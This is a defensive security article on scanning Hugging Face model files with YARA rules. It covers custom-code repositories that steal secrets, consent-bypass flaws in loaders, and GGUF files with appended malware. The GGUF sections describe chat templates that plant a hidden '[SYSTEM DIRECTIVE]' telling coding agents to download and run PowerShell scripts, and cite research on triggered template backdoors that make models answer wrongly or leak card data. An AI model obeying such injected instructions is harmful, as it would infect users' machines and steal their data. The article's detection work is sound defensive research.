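The rule can find copies that someone has already downloaded, but it is poor protection against the next upload. Within five hours the agent had changed its account name, the model's name and the software it was looking for, and replacing a marker string takes less effort than any of those changes. The attack also works without these markers, unlike the paste address in the fake Privacy Filter, so the next version can leave them out.

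The account's internal ID stayed the same when its name changed, so it is a better indicator than the name. The ID appears in the hub's records but not necessarily in the files, so the program that calls YARA has to check it.

### A rule for stealing through the hub

Another attacker could replace every marker and still need to read secrets and write them somewhere. The following rules describe those two actions separately, and the last one requires both in the same file:

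```
rule Reads_Machine_Secrets : capability
{
    strings:
        $proc = /\/proc\/[^\/\s]{1,20}\/environ/
        $kube = "secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount"
        $all  = /(dict|dumps)\(\s{0,4}os\.environ\b|os\.environ\.(copy|items)\(/
    condition:
        any of them
}

rule Writes_To_Hub : capability
{
    strings:
        $api    = /\/api\/(models|datasets|spaces)\/[^\r\n]{1,200}\/commit\//
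        $commit = "create_commit" fullword
        $file   = "upload_file" fullword
        $folder = "upload_folder" fullword
    condition:
        any of them
}

rule Sends_Secrets_To_Hub : behaviour
{
    condition:
        Reads_Machine_Secrets and Writes_To_Hub
}
```

On Linux, `/proc/1/environ` holds the environment of process 1, which in a container is usually the main program. The pattern also matches other process numbers and placeholders such as `{pid}`. `$all` matches code that reads the whole environment at once. A pattern for `os.environ` alone would produce too many false positives to be useful, because ordinary model code often reads single variables, for example to find the cache folder.

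`Writes_To_Hub` matches the web address of the commit interface and three functions in Hugging Face's Python library that use it. The address pattern includes datasets because of a malicious npm package, `js-logger-pack`, that JFrog reported in April 2026. The package downloaded its payloads from a public Hugging Face repository and uploaded stolen files to private datasets there, according to VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face*. The two campaigns have no known connection, but a rule for writing to the hub is relevant to both, while markers specific to one don't help detect the other.

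The combined rule should match the Python modules in `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` if their strings are readable. It doesn't test file name or size because the agent also put the code in the two `.bin` files. If a pickle contains the code as plain text, the rule matches it too. The patterns are long enough that chance matches in weights are not a concern.

Training scripts are the most likely source of false positives because they may copy the environment to start a helper process and later upload a finished model with `upload_folder`. Removing `$all` would eliminate most of these matches, but the rule would then miss code that steals only its own process's variables. It is better to keep the pattern and give more weight to a match in a module that the loader imports, since code that defines a model's layers rarely needs to upload files.

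The payload also has to contain the attacker's write token, because the victim's token normally gives no access to the attacker's repository. Hugging Face tokens are easy to recognise:

```
$token = /\bhf_[A-Za-z0-9]{34}\b/
```

A match together with `Writes_To_Hub` deserves prompt attention even without any sign of stolen secrets. Sometimes it will only mean that an author published a token by mistake and needs to revoke it.

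Network indicators are weak in this case because a machine that downloads models must be able to reach Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup suggests letting model servers download from the hub while a proxy blocks POST requests to the commit addresses of models. The block should also cover datasets, given what the npm package did.

### What a match on auto_map means

A rule for the configuration file itself is short:

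```
rule Config_Names_Custom_Code : triage
{
    meta:
        description = "Configuration that names Python code for a loader"
    strings:
        $key      = "\"auto_map\""
        $entry    = /"Auto\w{1,60}"\s{0,8}:\s{0,8}(\[\s{0,40}(null,\s{0,40})?)?"[^"]{1,200}\.\w{1,80}"/
        $pipeline = /"_class_name"\s{0,8}:\s{0,8}\[/
    condition:
        filename endswith ".json" and
        (($key and $entry) or $pipeline)
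}
```

`$entry` matches a generic class name followed by a file and a class. The optional bracket and `null` allow for tokenizers, whose entries are often lists with one `null` item. `$pipeline` covers Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. In Diffusers, a list in this field names a custom file and class.

The rule matches the malicious configuration, but it would also match DeepSeek-R1 and thousands of other legitimate models. Siddiq and colleagues found roughly 45,000 repositories with custom code. Even if only a tenth of them used `auto_map`, the rule would match 4,500 repositories, nearly all harmless, and this campaign added only a handful. A team that blocked every match would block some of the most popular open models, and its users would soon ask it to switch the rule off.

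Better patterns cannot fix this either, because the malicious `auto_map` has the same form as a legitimate one. The agent named its files `configuration_evil.py` and `modeling_evil.py`, but few attackers will choose names that reveal their intent. A match should therefore only trigger a closer inspection of the repository, starting with the modules listed in the configuration.

Custom code needs an explanation when `model_type` names an architecture that `transformers` already includes, so checking for this combination can help set priorities. The code may be legitimate, since some publishers modify Llama's attention code to handle longer texts. The check requires an up-to-date list of built-in architectures, which is easier to maintain in a program than in a YARA rule. A program can also parse the JSON properly, while a text pattern depends on how the key is written in the file.

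### Combining matches from several files

The configuration rule and the behaviour rule each give half of the answer. `config.json` shows that a module will run, and the module shows what it does. No single YARA rule can connect the two, so another program has to collect the matches for the whole repository:

```
check_repository(repo, commit):
    files = download every file at that commit, loading none of them
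    for each file in files:
        matches[file] = YARA rules that match the file or its contents

    # find the Python files that a loader would import
    to_visit = modules named in auto_map or in a custom pipeline setting
    imported = empty set
    while to_visit is not empty:
        module = remove one item from to_visit
        if module is already in imported:
            continue
        if module belongs to another repository:
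            fetch it and its imports at a fixed commit
            run the YARA rules on them and store the matches
        if module is missing or cannot be parsed:
            mark the result "incomplete" and continue
        add module to imported
        add the local files that it imports to to_visit

    # combine the evidence
    together = all rules matched by any file in imported

    if any file matches an indicator rule
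       or a weight file matches a pickle or behaviour rule
       or together contains a behaviour rule
       or together contains Reads_Machine_Secrets and Writes_To_Hub:
        return "hold", with the files and rules involved
    if the result is "incomplete"
       or imported is not empty and the repository has no weights:
        return "hold", with the reason
    if imported is not empty or any other file matches a behaviour rule:
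        return "inspect"
    return "no finding"
```

"Hold" means nobody loads the model until a person has cleared it. "Inspect" means the model goes through a slower check, such as a Semgrep scan of the imported modules or a review by someone who knows model code.

The test on `together` catches an attack that `Sends_Secrets_To_Hub` misses. If one module reads the secrets and another uploads them, neither file matches the combined rule, but the program finds both capabilities among the modules that load together. GuardDog assigns a lower severity when the two capabilities are in separate files, which makes sense for a package whose files may be unrelated. Here the imports show that both modules will run in the same process, so there is no reason to lower the severity.

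For `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, the output could include this chain:

```
config.json  ->  modeling_evil.py  ->  Sends_Secrets_To_Hub
```

An analyst can check that claim in about a minute. DeepSeek-R1 would get "inspect", assuming that its modules match no behaviour rule. `mistral-7b-utterance` would be held even if every string in it were disguised, because it has custom code and no weights. No YARA rule could perform this test. The test needs a list of exceptions, because some legitimate repositories contain only an architecture or a tokenizer. A repository presented as a 7-billion-parameter model but containing no parameters should not be on that list.

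A program that follows imports by only reading the source may miss some modules, because Python code can work out a module's name while it runs. The procedure therefore scans every file and sends a behaviour match in a seemingly unused script to inspection instead of ignoring it. Such matches will be common in repositories with old training code.

### Loading flaws that bypassed consent

Running this check only on models for which users set `trust_remote_code=True` is unwise. Each of six vulnerabilities with 2026 identifiers could let a repository's code run even though the user had left the flag off.

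| Identifier | Affected versions | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM from 0.10.1, before 0.14.0 | The program loaded `auto_map` modules without checking the flag |
| CVE-2026-4372 | `transformers` from 4.56.0, before 5.3.0 | A configuration field could make the library fetch and run code |
| CVE-2026-5241 | `transformers` 5.2.0, for LightGlue models | The library took the user's consent from the repository's own configuration |
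| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | Some ways of loading a model skipped the step that contained the check |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | The check and the loader used different tests for custom code |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | The repository could change between the check and the load |

The closest flaw to this case is the one in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* states that a repository's code could run as soon as the server started. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* lists eight affected releases. On any of them, a malicious `auto_map` entry would have been enough to run the repository's code without the user's agreement.

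Sources differ on which versions of `transformers` CVE-2026-4372 affects. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) includes every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* gives the narrower range in the table and adds that the machine must also have the `kernels` package. Pluto found the flaw and traced it to the release that introduced it, so its range is probably right. That would mean users were exposed for about six months, from August 29, 2025, to March 4, 2026.

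Two of these flaws left a trace that a configuration rule can find:

```
rule Config_Consent_Bypass_Fields : triage
{
    meta:
        description = "Configuration fields involved in two 2026 transformers flaws"
    strings:
        $internal = "\"_attn_implementation_internal\""
        $consent  = /"trust_remote_code"\s{0,8}:\s{0,8}true/
    condition:
        filename endswith ".json" and any of them
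}
```

`$internal` is the field behind CVE-2026-4372. Tarre (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* that Pluto advises treating its presence in a cached `config.json` as a warning sign. This is much stronger evidence than `auto_map`, because the field is for the library's internal use and publishers have no need to set it. A match could still be harmless if a tool saved all of a model's internal settings.

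`$consent` is based on the flaw in LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two images. Red Hat (2026) explains that the LightGlue configuration class read `trust_remote_code` from `config.json`, which overrode the user's choice. Because the class has a setting of that name, `$consent` could also match a legitimate LightGlue repository. In other repositories the line is odd, since the user should decide whether to trust remote code.

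Attacks that exploit the Diffusers flaws leave less for such a rule to find. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced all the flaws to one design mistake. The library checked for consent while downloading a model but imported the code in a later step, so code the check had missed could still run. An attacker exploiting CVE-2026-44827 didn't have to change the configuration, so `Config_Names_Custom_Code` would have found nothing. A scan of a Diffusers repository should therefore treat every Python file as code that might run when the model loads.

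Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed the flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads a module. Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, 2026, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives May 1. The public vulnerability records came later. Zaban and Shani date the one for the timing flaw to May 20, while GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) gives July 15. A team that upgrades only when a vulnerability record appears could have run the old version for weeks after the fix was available.

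The timing flaw also applies to scanning, because the publisher may change the code after a scanner checks a repository and before a server loads its default branch. `check_repository` therefore takes a commit as an argument, and the server has to load the same commit. Zaban and Shani found a related problem in `transformers` that arises after a user has given consent. In some cases the library read the configuration from one commit and the Python module from a newer one, and it printed a warning but ran the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

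Loading the scanned copy from disk avoids downloading its files a second time. In Diffusers before 0.38.0, however, loading from a local folder also skipped the consent check, which was part of the download step, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*. If a team downloaded a model, scanned it and then loaded the local copy, any malicious component that the YARA rules missed would have run without that check.

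## Chat templates and appended programs in GGUF files: the Mir2k and timdedid models of November 2026

GGUF runtimes such as llama.cpp and LM Studio load no pickles and import no Python from the repository, so most of the attacks described so far don't work on them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 27, 2026) described five malicious GGUF models that used other methods. Two, from the account Mir2k, had a Windows program attached after the weights. The other three, from the account timdedid, had a chat template that gave false instructions to coding agents, which are programs that let a model run commands. In both cases, loading the model did no harm by itself, because a person or an agent still had to run a command that the template had introduced.

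### From the header to the last tensor

A GGUF file has no index. As amaljithkuttamath, in *What's Actually Inside a GGUF File?*, explains, a program reads it in one pass from the start:

```
magic            4 bytes, "GGUF"
version          4 bytes
tensor count     8 bytes
metadata count   8 bytes
metadata         a key, a type and a value for each entry
tensor table     name, dimensions, number format and offset of each tensor
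padding          up to the next alignment boundary
tensor data      the weights
```

The offsets count from the start of the tensor data. The alignment is 32 bytes unless a metadata entry, `general.alignment`, sets another value.

The chat template is one of the metadata entries and looks like this on disk:

```
17 00 00 00 00 00 00 00      length of the key: 23
tokenizer.chat_template      the key
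08 00 00 00                  type of the value: text
(8 bytes)                    length of the template
(the template itself)
```

The metadata also holds the model's vocabulary, often more than 100,000 short strings, each stored with its length, so the template can start several megabytes into the file.

Runtimes read only the byte ranges that the header and tensor table point to, so anything after the last tensor has no effect on how the model loads or answers. According to Düzgün, no runtime warns about it.

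### The scan of November 26

Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). The scanner fetched only the beginning and end of the files and parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then reviewed the suspicious results by hand and removed security tests and research samples, which left the five models.

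There may be others. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April, over three times the number of templates Malspark parsed in November. Repositories usually offer the same model in several sizes, so the scan may have read only some of the files in each. If so, it could have missed a malicious template, because an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the file people download contains a different one, as Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned in July 2025.

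Another static audit, *Canary*, covered 185,000 GGUF models and reported 24 malicious templates. The two totals are hard to compare because a poisoned template that a researcher uploaded as a demonstration may count as malicious in one audit and not in the other.

The five models had 1,502 downloads on the day of the scan and 2,428 a day later, 1,946 of them for the two Mir2k models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives 2,807 for November 28. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out, though Düzgün's title counts the downloads as victims. Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, but on November 29 KIberblick found a copy of the timdedid model still available in Ollama's library, with the same hash as the malicious file.

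### Mir2k: the program first, the trigger later

The Mir2k account dates from November 22. It created 14 repositories that day, 12 of them empty and named after models people were expecting, such as `Qwen4-27B`. It uploaded its two real models, both advertised as uncensored, on November 22 and 24. Their chat templates were clean, but each file already contained a remote-access program called ollie after the last tensor.

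Ollie is 11.47 megabytes long, mostly because it includes a client for the anonymity network Tor. It steals browser passwords, records keystrokes, targets cryptocurrency wallets and mines Monero when the computer is idle. In the first model, the program is an ordinary Windows executable. Roughly 500 kilobytes of filler come after it, which hides it from any scanner that checks just the final few kilobytes. In the second model, the program is compressed with raw Deflate, the method used in ZIP files but without the ZIP headers, so it has no signature.

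On November 26 Mir2k replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates add a hidden system message in French that tells the model to begin every answer with a particular line of PowerShell. If the user pastes this line into PowerShell, it finds the model file on the disk, extracts the program from the end of the file and runs it. The first version of the line looks for the model at a fixed path in the Downloads folder. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the second searches the user's whole profile, so it also works for people who have moved the file.

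Before November 26, a scan of the templates alone would have found nothing wrong with either model, but the appended data was detectable from the first upload. Anyone who downloaded either model before that date still has the program on disk, but not the trigger.

### timdedid: false orders for agents

The timdedid account uploaded three identical copies of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on November 21 and 22 and aimed them at people who work in security. If the user's message contains "What is", one of the most common ways to start a question, the chat template inserts text headed `[SYSTEM DIRECTIVE]`. The text contains instructions for an agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script from a WordPress site and run it in a hidden window. There is nothing unusual in the weights or after them.

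Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and an agent has permission to carry it out. It poses little risk to a user who only chats with the model, without an agent.

### How well poisoned templates work

Pillar Security showed that a GGUF template can carry hidden instructions, then worked with Fujitsu Research of Europe to test how reliably models follow them. Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with a clean and a poisoned template, and with and without a trigger phrase in the prompt, on 500 questions per combination. When the prompt contained the trigger phrase "please answer precisely", the poisoned template inserted an instruction to give plausible wrong answers.

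Mean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the poisoned template and the trigger phrase were used together. Either one alone changed it very little. In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web address in the reply. Models did so 90% of the time when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was inside a hidden comment and 67% when it was in Base64. They never did so without the trigger. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates on the four engines differed by less than five percentage points on average, which is unsurprising because every engine gives the model the same text.

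The results for agents varied much more. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's order in 61% of triggered episodes and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%, but Qwen3-8B in only 19%. In most of its failures, Qwen3-8B either concentrated on the user's task while reasoning or ran out of space to reason. The timdedid account used a smaller model from the same family, so 19% is probably a better guide than the higher figures to how often its attack would succeed, although its trigger and order were different.

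Defences against prompt injection did not help much. They usually mark or filter text from web pages, emails and tools, whereas a template adds its text to the system message before the agent starts work. On a second benchmark, one defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face. The platform's scanners, which look for known malware and unsafe pickles, raised no warning.

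### Rules for commands in a template

Malspark published four YARA rules with its report, and ThreatRoundup includes them in its advice on searching for the two campaigns. The rules below are separate from Malspark's and use the campaigns' published details.

Because the template's length is stored just before its text, a rule can search exactly the template and nothing else:

```
rule GGUF_Template_Contains_Command : behaviour
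{
    meta:
        description = "GGUF chat template that mentions programs or Python internals"
    strings:
        // key length, key, and the type number for text: 35 bytes
        $entry  = "\x17\x00\x00\x00\x00\x00\x00\x00tokenizer.chat_template\x08\x00\x00\x00"
        $c_ps   = "powershell" nocase
        $c_file = /\.(exe|ps1|bat|gguf)\b/ nocase
        $c_zip  = "DeflateStream" nocase
        $c_py   = /__(class|globals|subclasses|builtins|import)__/
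    condition:
        uint32(0) == 0x46554747 and
        any of ($c_*) in
            (@entry[1] + 43 .. @entry[1] + 43 + uint32(@entry[1] + 35))
}
```

The pattern `$entry` is 35 bytes long, so the template's length is stored at `@entry[1] + 35`. The length takes up eight bytes, so the text starts at `@entry[1] + 43`. The range excludes chance matches in the weights and words like "powershell" in the model's vocabulary, which would otherwise make the rule match many ordinary models.

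The rule should match all five models in their final form. The Mir2k line searches for a `.gguf` file and writes an `.exe`, while the timdedid instruction names a PowerShell tool and a `.ps1` script. A chat template rarely needs to mention any of these. The most likely false positive is a coding model whose template describes a PowerShell tool.

`$c_py` is meant to match a different kind of attack, in which the template tries to run Python code on the machine that renders it. JFrog traces the only publicly known case in GGUF to versions of llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72. Newer versions and other GGUF programs, such as Ollama, are not vulnerable. The fix in 0.2.72 does not protect against Mir2k or timdedid, because their templates use only ordinary Jinja.

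A GGUF file can also contain extra templates under longer keys, such as `tokenizer.chat_template.tool_use`, which a runtime may choose when the model has tools. The rule misses these because the key and its length differ. They need their own pattern, especially since a tool-use template would be a good place to put an attack on agents. For models in other formats, the `$c_` patterns work directly on `chat_template.jinja`.

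An indicator rule can cover both campaigns and the infected machines too:

```
rule GGUF_Campaigns_November_2026 : indicator
{
    strings:
        $script = "uploads/2023/11/value.ps1"
        $drop   = /Temp\\{1,4}payload\.ps1/ nocase
        $log1   = "ollie_task.log" ascii wide
        $log2   = "ollie_reenable.log" ascii wide
        $photo  = "ollie_cam.bmp" ascii wide
    condition:
        any of them
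}
```

The first two patterns come from timdedid's instruction to the agent. The regular expression accepts several backslashes because a template may have to double them. The other three patterns are names of files that ollie creates. If these names are readable in the program, the patterns will match it both inside the first Mir2k model and after extraction, but they cannot match the compressed copy in the second model.

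### Trigger phrases and instructions in ordinary words

A template that waits for a phrase has to compare the phrase with the user's message. The following pattern, used with the same range as before, looks for this comparison:

```
$test = /["'][A-Za-z]{1,20}[ ,][^"'<>\r\n]{1,80}["']\s{1,4}in\s{1,4}[\w.()\[\]'"-]{0,60}content/
```

It matches a quoted text of at least two words, the word `in`, and an expression that ends in `content`. The second word is necessary because legitimate templates make similar comparisons with text that contains no spaces. Templates for vision models often check whether `'image'` is in the content, and templates for reasoning models look for the marker that closes the model's reasoning.

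This requirement makes the pattern miss some trigger phrases. In one of Fogel and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned template activated when a web page contained both "Card Number" and "CVV", then made a browser agent send the customer's card details to the researchers' server. The pattern could find the first phrase but not the second. It also misses templates that copy the message into a variable with another name before the comparison, as many harmless templates do. A model that legitimately lets users switch on a feature by typing a phrase would also match, so a match should lead only to a review.

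Fogel and colleagues suggest a broader test that looks for a loop over the messages, a comparison of the user's text with a fixed phrase, and a later insertion into the system message, together with commanding language or a web address. They write that this test would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation. With only two files, both made by the researchers, this is weak evidence of how well the test would work on files made by others.

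Some attacks contain nothing a rule can search for. The template that made models answer wrongly contains no command, file name or address, only an English sentence about how to answer questions. An attacker can word such a sentence in countless ways and in any language, as Mir2k's French message shows. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a backdoor that uses the template to place its instruction in the system prompt. If that instruction tells the model when to act, the template needs no code to check for a trigger. Many honest publishers also put system prompts in their templates, and a byte pattern can't distinguish their instructions from an attacker's.

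Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template and comparing it line by line with the one the model's developer published. This works better here and makes an added block obvious, but it also flags every change that companies make for good reasons, as they often do.

The PyPI page for *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that renders a model's chat template with a fixed set of conversations and reports where the prompt differs from the source model's. Harmless rewording of the template's code doesn't affect this check, and it would expose Mir2k's system message, which is always present. It would probably miss a template poisoned with a trigger phrase, since that template produces the same prompt as the clean one until somebody uses the phrase.

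All of this is easier because there are few distinct templates. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 in 1.8 million files, an average of nearly 600 files per template. A rule author can test a new rule on every known template and read all the matches. A team can also keep hashes of the templates it has reviewed and look only at files with a new template. Users of llama.cpp can avoid the embedded template by supplying a reviewed one with `--chat-template-file`.

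### A Windows program among the weights

The program in the first Mir2k model is not compressed, so a byte pattern can find it if the pattern is too long to match the weights by chance. In *N* random bytes, a given pattern of *k* bytes appears by chance about *N* / 256^*k* times. For a file of 10 billion bytes, this gives:

| Pattern | Length in bytes | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|---|
| `MZ`, the start of a Windows program | 2 | 153,000 |
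| The start of a gzip file | 3 | 596 |
| The start of a ZIP file | 4 | 2.3 |
| The start of a 7z file | 6 | 0.00004 |
| Any eight-byte pattern | 8 | 0.0000000005 |

A rule that reports ZIP signatures inside weight files would therefore match about 90% of harmless 10-gigabyte models. The six-byte 7z signature would appear by chance about nine times in all 2.56 petabytes of GGUF data on Hugging Face, and an eight-byte pattern would most likely not appear.

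Real weights change these figures. In Q8_0, a common GGUF format, each weight is a whole number from -127 to 127, and small numbers are more common than large ones. Bytes near `00` and `FF` therefore appear more often than in random data. The letters M and Z are stored as 77 and 90, which are fairly large, so `MZ` should be rarer than the table suggests. A pattern with several zero bytes will be much more common than the table suggests.

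Nearly every Windows program contains a sentence that is long enough to make chance matches irrelevant:

```
rule GGUF_Holds_Windows_Program : behaviour
{
    meta:
        description = "GGUF file with a readable Windows program inside"
    strings:
        $dos = "This program cannot be run in DOS mode"
    condition:
        uint32(0) == 0x46554747 and
        for any i in (1..#dos) : (
            uint16(@dos[i] - 78) == 0x5A4D and                         // "MZ"
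            uint32(@dos[i] - 78 + uint32(@dos[i] - 18)) == 0x00004550  // "PE"
        )
}
```

Most compilers put this sentence 78 bytes after the start of the program. The first number test checks for `MZ` 78 bytes before the sentence. The second follows a pointer in the program's header to the letters `PE`, which start the main Windows header. Together, the tests confirm that the sentence belongs to a program and is not a quotation in the metadata.

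A rule could also start from `MZ` and apply the same pointer test to every occurrence. It would be almost as accurate, since a chance `MZ` would pass the test about one time in four billion. But the engine would have to record and check some 153,000 positions in a 10-gigabyte file. By default, both YARA engines also stop recording matches of a pattern after the first million. A 65-gigabyte file of random bytes would reach this limit near its end, which is where Mir2k put its program.

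The sentence rule should match the first Mir2k model from the day of its upload. Hugging Face's own virus scan did not help, and one likely reason is that it covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. The rule can't match the compressed program in the second model.

### Finding the end of the tensor data

The file's extra length is useful evidence of the compressed program. A parser can calculate the correct length by reading the metadata and the tensor table, rounding the position after them up to the alignment boundary, and finding the tensor that ends furthest into the file.

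Suppose the tensor table ends at byte 5,913,601. With an alignment of 32, the tensor data starts at 5,913,632. The last tensor has an offset of 4,000,000,000 and contains 4,096 × 4,096 weights in Q8_0 format. This format stores 32 weights in 34 bytes, two for a shared scale and one for each weight:

```
weights in the tensor     4,096 × 4,096          =    16,777,216
bytes in the tensor       16,777,216 / 32 × 34   =    17,825,792
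end of the tensor data    5,913,632
                          + 4,000,000,000
                          + 17,825,792           = 4,023,739,424
actual file size                                   4,035,700,000
bytes left over                                       11,960,576
```

About 12 megabytes are left over, roughly the size of ollie with its filler. An ordinary file has at most 31 bytes left over, because some programs also pad the last tensor to the alignment boundary. The calculation doesn't depend on what the extra bytes contain, so compressing them doesn't affect it.

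A YARA condition can't do this calculation. It can read a number at a known position and repeat a test in a loop, but it can't carry a changing position from one round of the loop to the next. In a GGUF file, each metadata entry starts where the previous one ends, and a vocabulary of 100,000 texts adds 100,000 such steps before the parser reaches the tensor table.

Düzgün's free tool, `gguf-radar`, includes the necessary parser. It checks the template and the bytes after the last tensor without running anything, and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. KIberblick, which had not tested the tool, advises reading the code and running it in isolation because the tool's repository was only two days old.

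A team that wants the result inside YARA can write a custom module that parses the file and provides the end of the data as a field. This means building and maintaining its own version of the engine, with a parser that has to cope with hostile files. It is simpler to run a separate parser first and pass the position as an external variable. Here `tensor_end` is the calculated end, rounded up to the alignment boundary:

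```
rule GGUF_Data_After_Last_Tensor : triage
{
    condition:
        uint32(0) == 0x46554747 and
        tensor_end > 0 and
        filesize > tensor_end
}
```

The parser has already determined whether data follows the tensors, so the rule only reports that result alongside those of the other rules. The `tensor_end` variable is more useful for setting a search range. A rule that searches `(tensor_end..filesize)` can look for short signatures in a few megabytes, where a four-byte pattern has less than a 1% chance of an accidental match.

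The table shows which checks should find which files. "Armed" means that the file has the template of November 26.

| File | Command in template | Readable Windows program | Data after last tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Mir2k model, clean template | No match | Match | Match |
| First Mir2k model, armed | Match | Match | Match |
| Second Mir2k model, clean template | No match | No match | Match |
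| Second Mir2k model, armed | Match | No match | Match |
| timdedid models | Match | No match | No match |
| Template that asks for wrong answers | No match | No match | No match |

Safetensors files don't have this weakness, because the loader rejects a file if the tensors listed in its header don't fill it exactly. An attacker can still append a program to a safetensors file, but the model then won't load, so it can't show the user a command. The chat template part of the attack works just as well with safetensors models.

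### Reading 2.56 petabytes

Reading all the GGUF data on Hugging Face would take 2.56 million seconds, or about 30 days, at one gigabyte per second, which is close to the speed of YARA-X with a large rule set. Downloading it over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take nearly eight months. Thirty fast machines could finish reading it in a day. Hugging Face could run that many, but it would be expensive for an outside researcher.

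Malspark avoided downloading whole files by using HTTP range requests, which retrieve part of a file. Fetching 16 megabytes for each of the 572,184 templates would total about 9 terabytes and take two and a half hours at 1 gigabyte per second. The scanner can then use the metadata and tensor table to find where the tensor data ends, and fetch only the bytes after that point with a second request. A normal file has none, or just a little padding. This is much more reliable than always reading the last few kilobytes.

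A scan of this kind never reads the weights, so it can't find anything hidden among them. Local Model Watch describes hiding places that Düzgün reproduced in the laboratory. One is the padding before the tensor data, which an attacker can enlarge to several megabytes by declaring an unusual alignment. A parser can detect this from the header alone. Another is a block of Q8_0 weights with a scale of zero. The runtime multiplies each number in the block by the scale, so the result is zero whatever the numbers are. An older method, EvilModel (2021), hid malware in the least significant bits of the weights.

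A program hidden this way still needs something to extract and start it. If the attacker uses the chat template to do that, as Mir2k did, `GGUF_Template_Contains_Command` is equally likely to find the command wherever the program is hidden. As with Python modules, the result applies only to the commit the scanner read.

A team that downloads a few models does not need to save time this way. The average GGUF repository in Malspark's scan holds about 11 gigabytes, which YARA can read in full in a little over 11 seconds. A full scan would find a readable program in the middle of the weights, but probably not one in zero-scale blocks. A two-byte scale interrupts the hidden data in those blocks after every 32 bytes, which splits the 38-byte sentence in `GGUF_Holds_Windows_Program`. A parser can look for the blocks themselves, since ordinary conversion seldom produces a zero scale followed by nonzero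 numbers.

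## Measuring misses and false alarms

Nobody appears to have published the precision and recall of a YARA rule set on model files. The published tests cover pickle scanners and antivirus engines. In the closest test of YARA, Siddiq and colleagues compiled 7,657 public rules and ran them on 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code. At least one rule matched in 2,562 repositories, or 6.98%. One rule, meant to recognise a 3D visualisation format called JT, produced 82.54% of the matches. The next two most frequent rules search for traces of the virtual machine programs VirtualBox and QEMU. The researchers saw no clear evidence of malware in these matches. The test shows how noisy general rules are on model code, but it could not measure how many attacks they would find because the researchers had no labels for which repositories were harmful.

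YARA was also one stage of MalHug, a scanner that ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes how MalHug extracted code from models and dataset scripts and traced where data flowed. Custom YARA rules covered what function names alone don't reveal, such as shell commands and disguised code. In 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, MalHug found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They had no labelled collection to test against, so they gave no precision or recall, and the YARA rules' contribution is unknown.

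### Precision, recall and F1

A test needs files that somebody has already labelled as malicious or harmless. A malicious file that the scanner misses is a false negative. The usual measures are:

```
precision           = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
recall              = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
false-positive rate = false positives / all harmless files
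F1                  = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower one. For example, if a tenth of the files are malicious and a scanner flags every file, its recall is 100%, its precision is 10% and its F1 is 18%.

*SafePickle* tests a classifier that learns to recognise malicious pickles from the proportions of their opcodes. Its developers collected 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, converted the pickles to equivalent Python code, and inspected the code without running it. They labelled 648 files as harmless and 79 as malicious. The table gives the results for their best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), and for five existing tools. The precision figures were calculated from the published rates.

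| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78% | 87.50% | 82% (published as 90.01%) |
| Fickling | 70% | 57.14% | 62.75% |
| Picklescan | 11% | 97.47% | 19.15% |
| ModelScan | 10% | 100% | 18.66% |
| VirusTotal | 80% | 7.69% | 14.04% |
| ClamAV | 75% | 3.80% | 7.23% |

The random forest's percentages are consistent with a test on 146 held-back files, in which it found 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. That gives a precision of 14/18, a recall of 14/16 and an F1 of 82%. The published F1 of 90.01% is the average of this figure and the 97.7% F1 for recognising harmless files. The existing tools' scores count malicious files only, so 82% is the fair figure to compare with them. The random forest still scores higher, though on only 16 malicious files.

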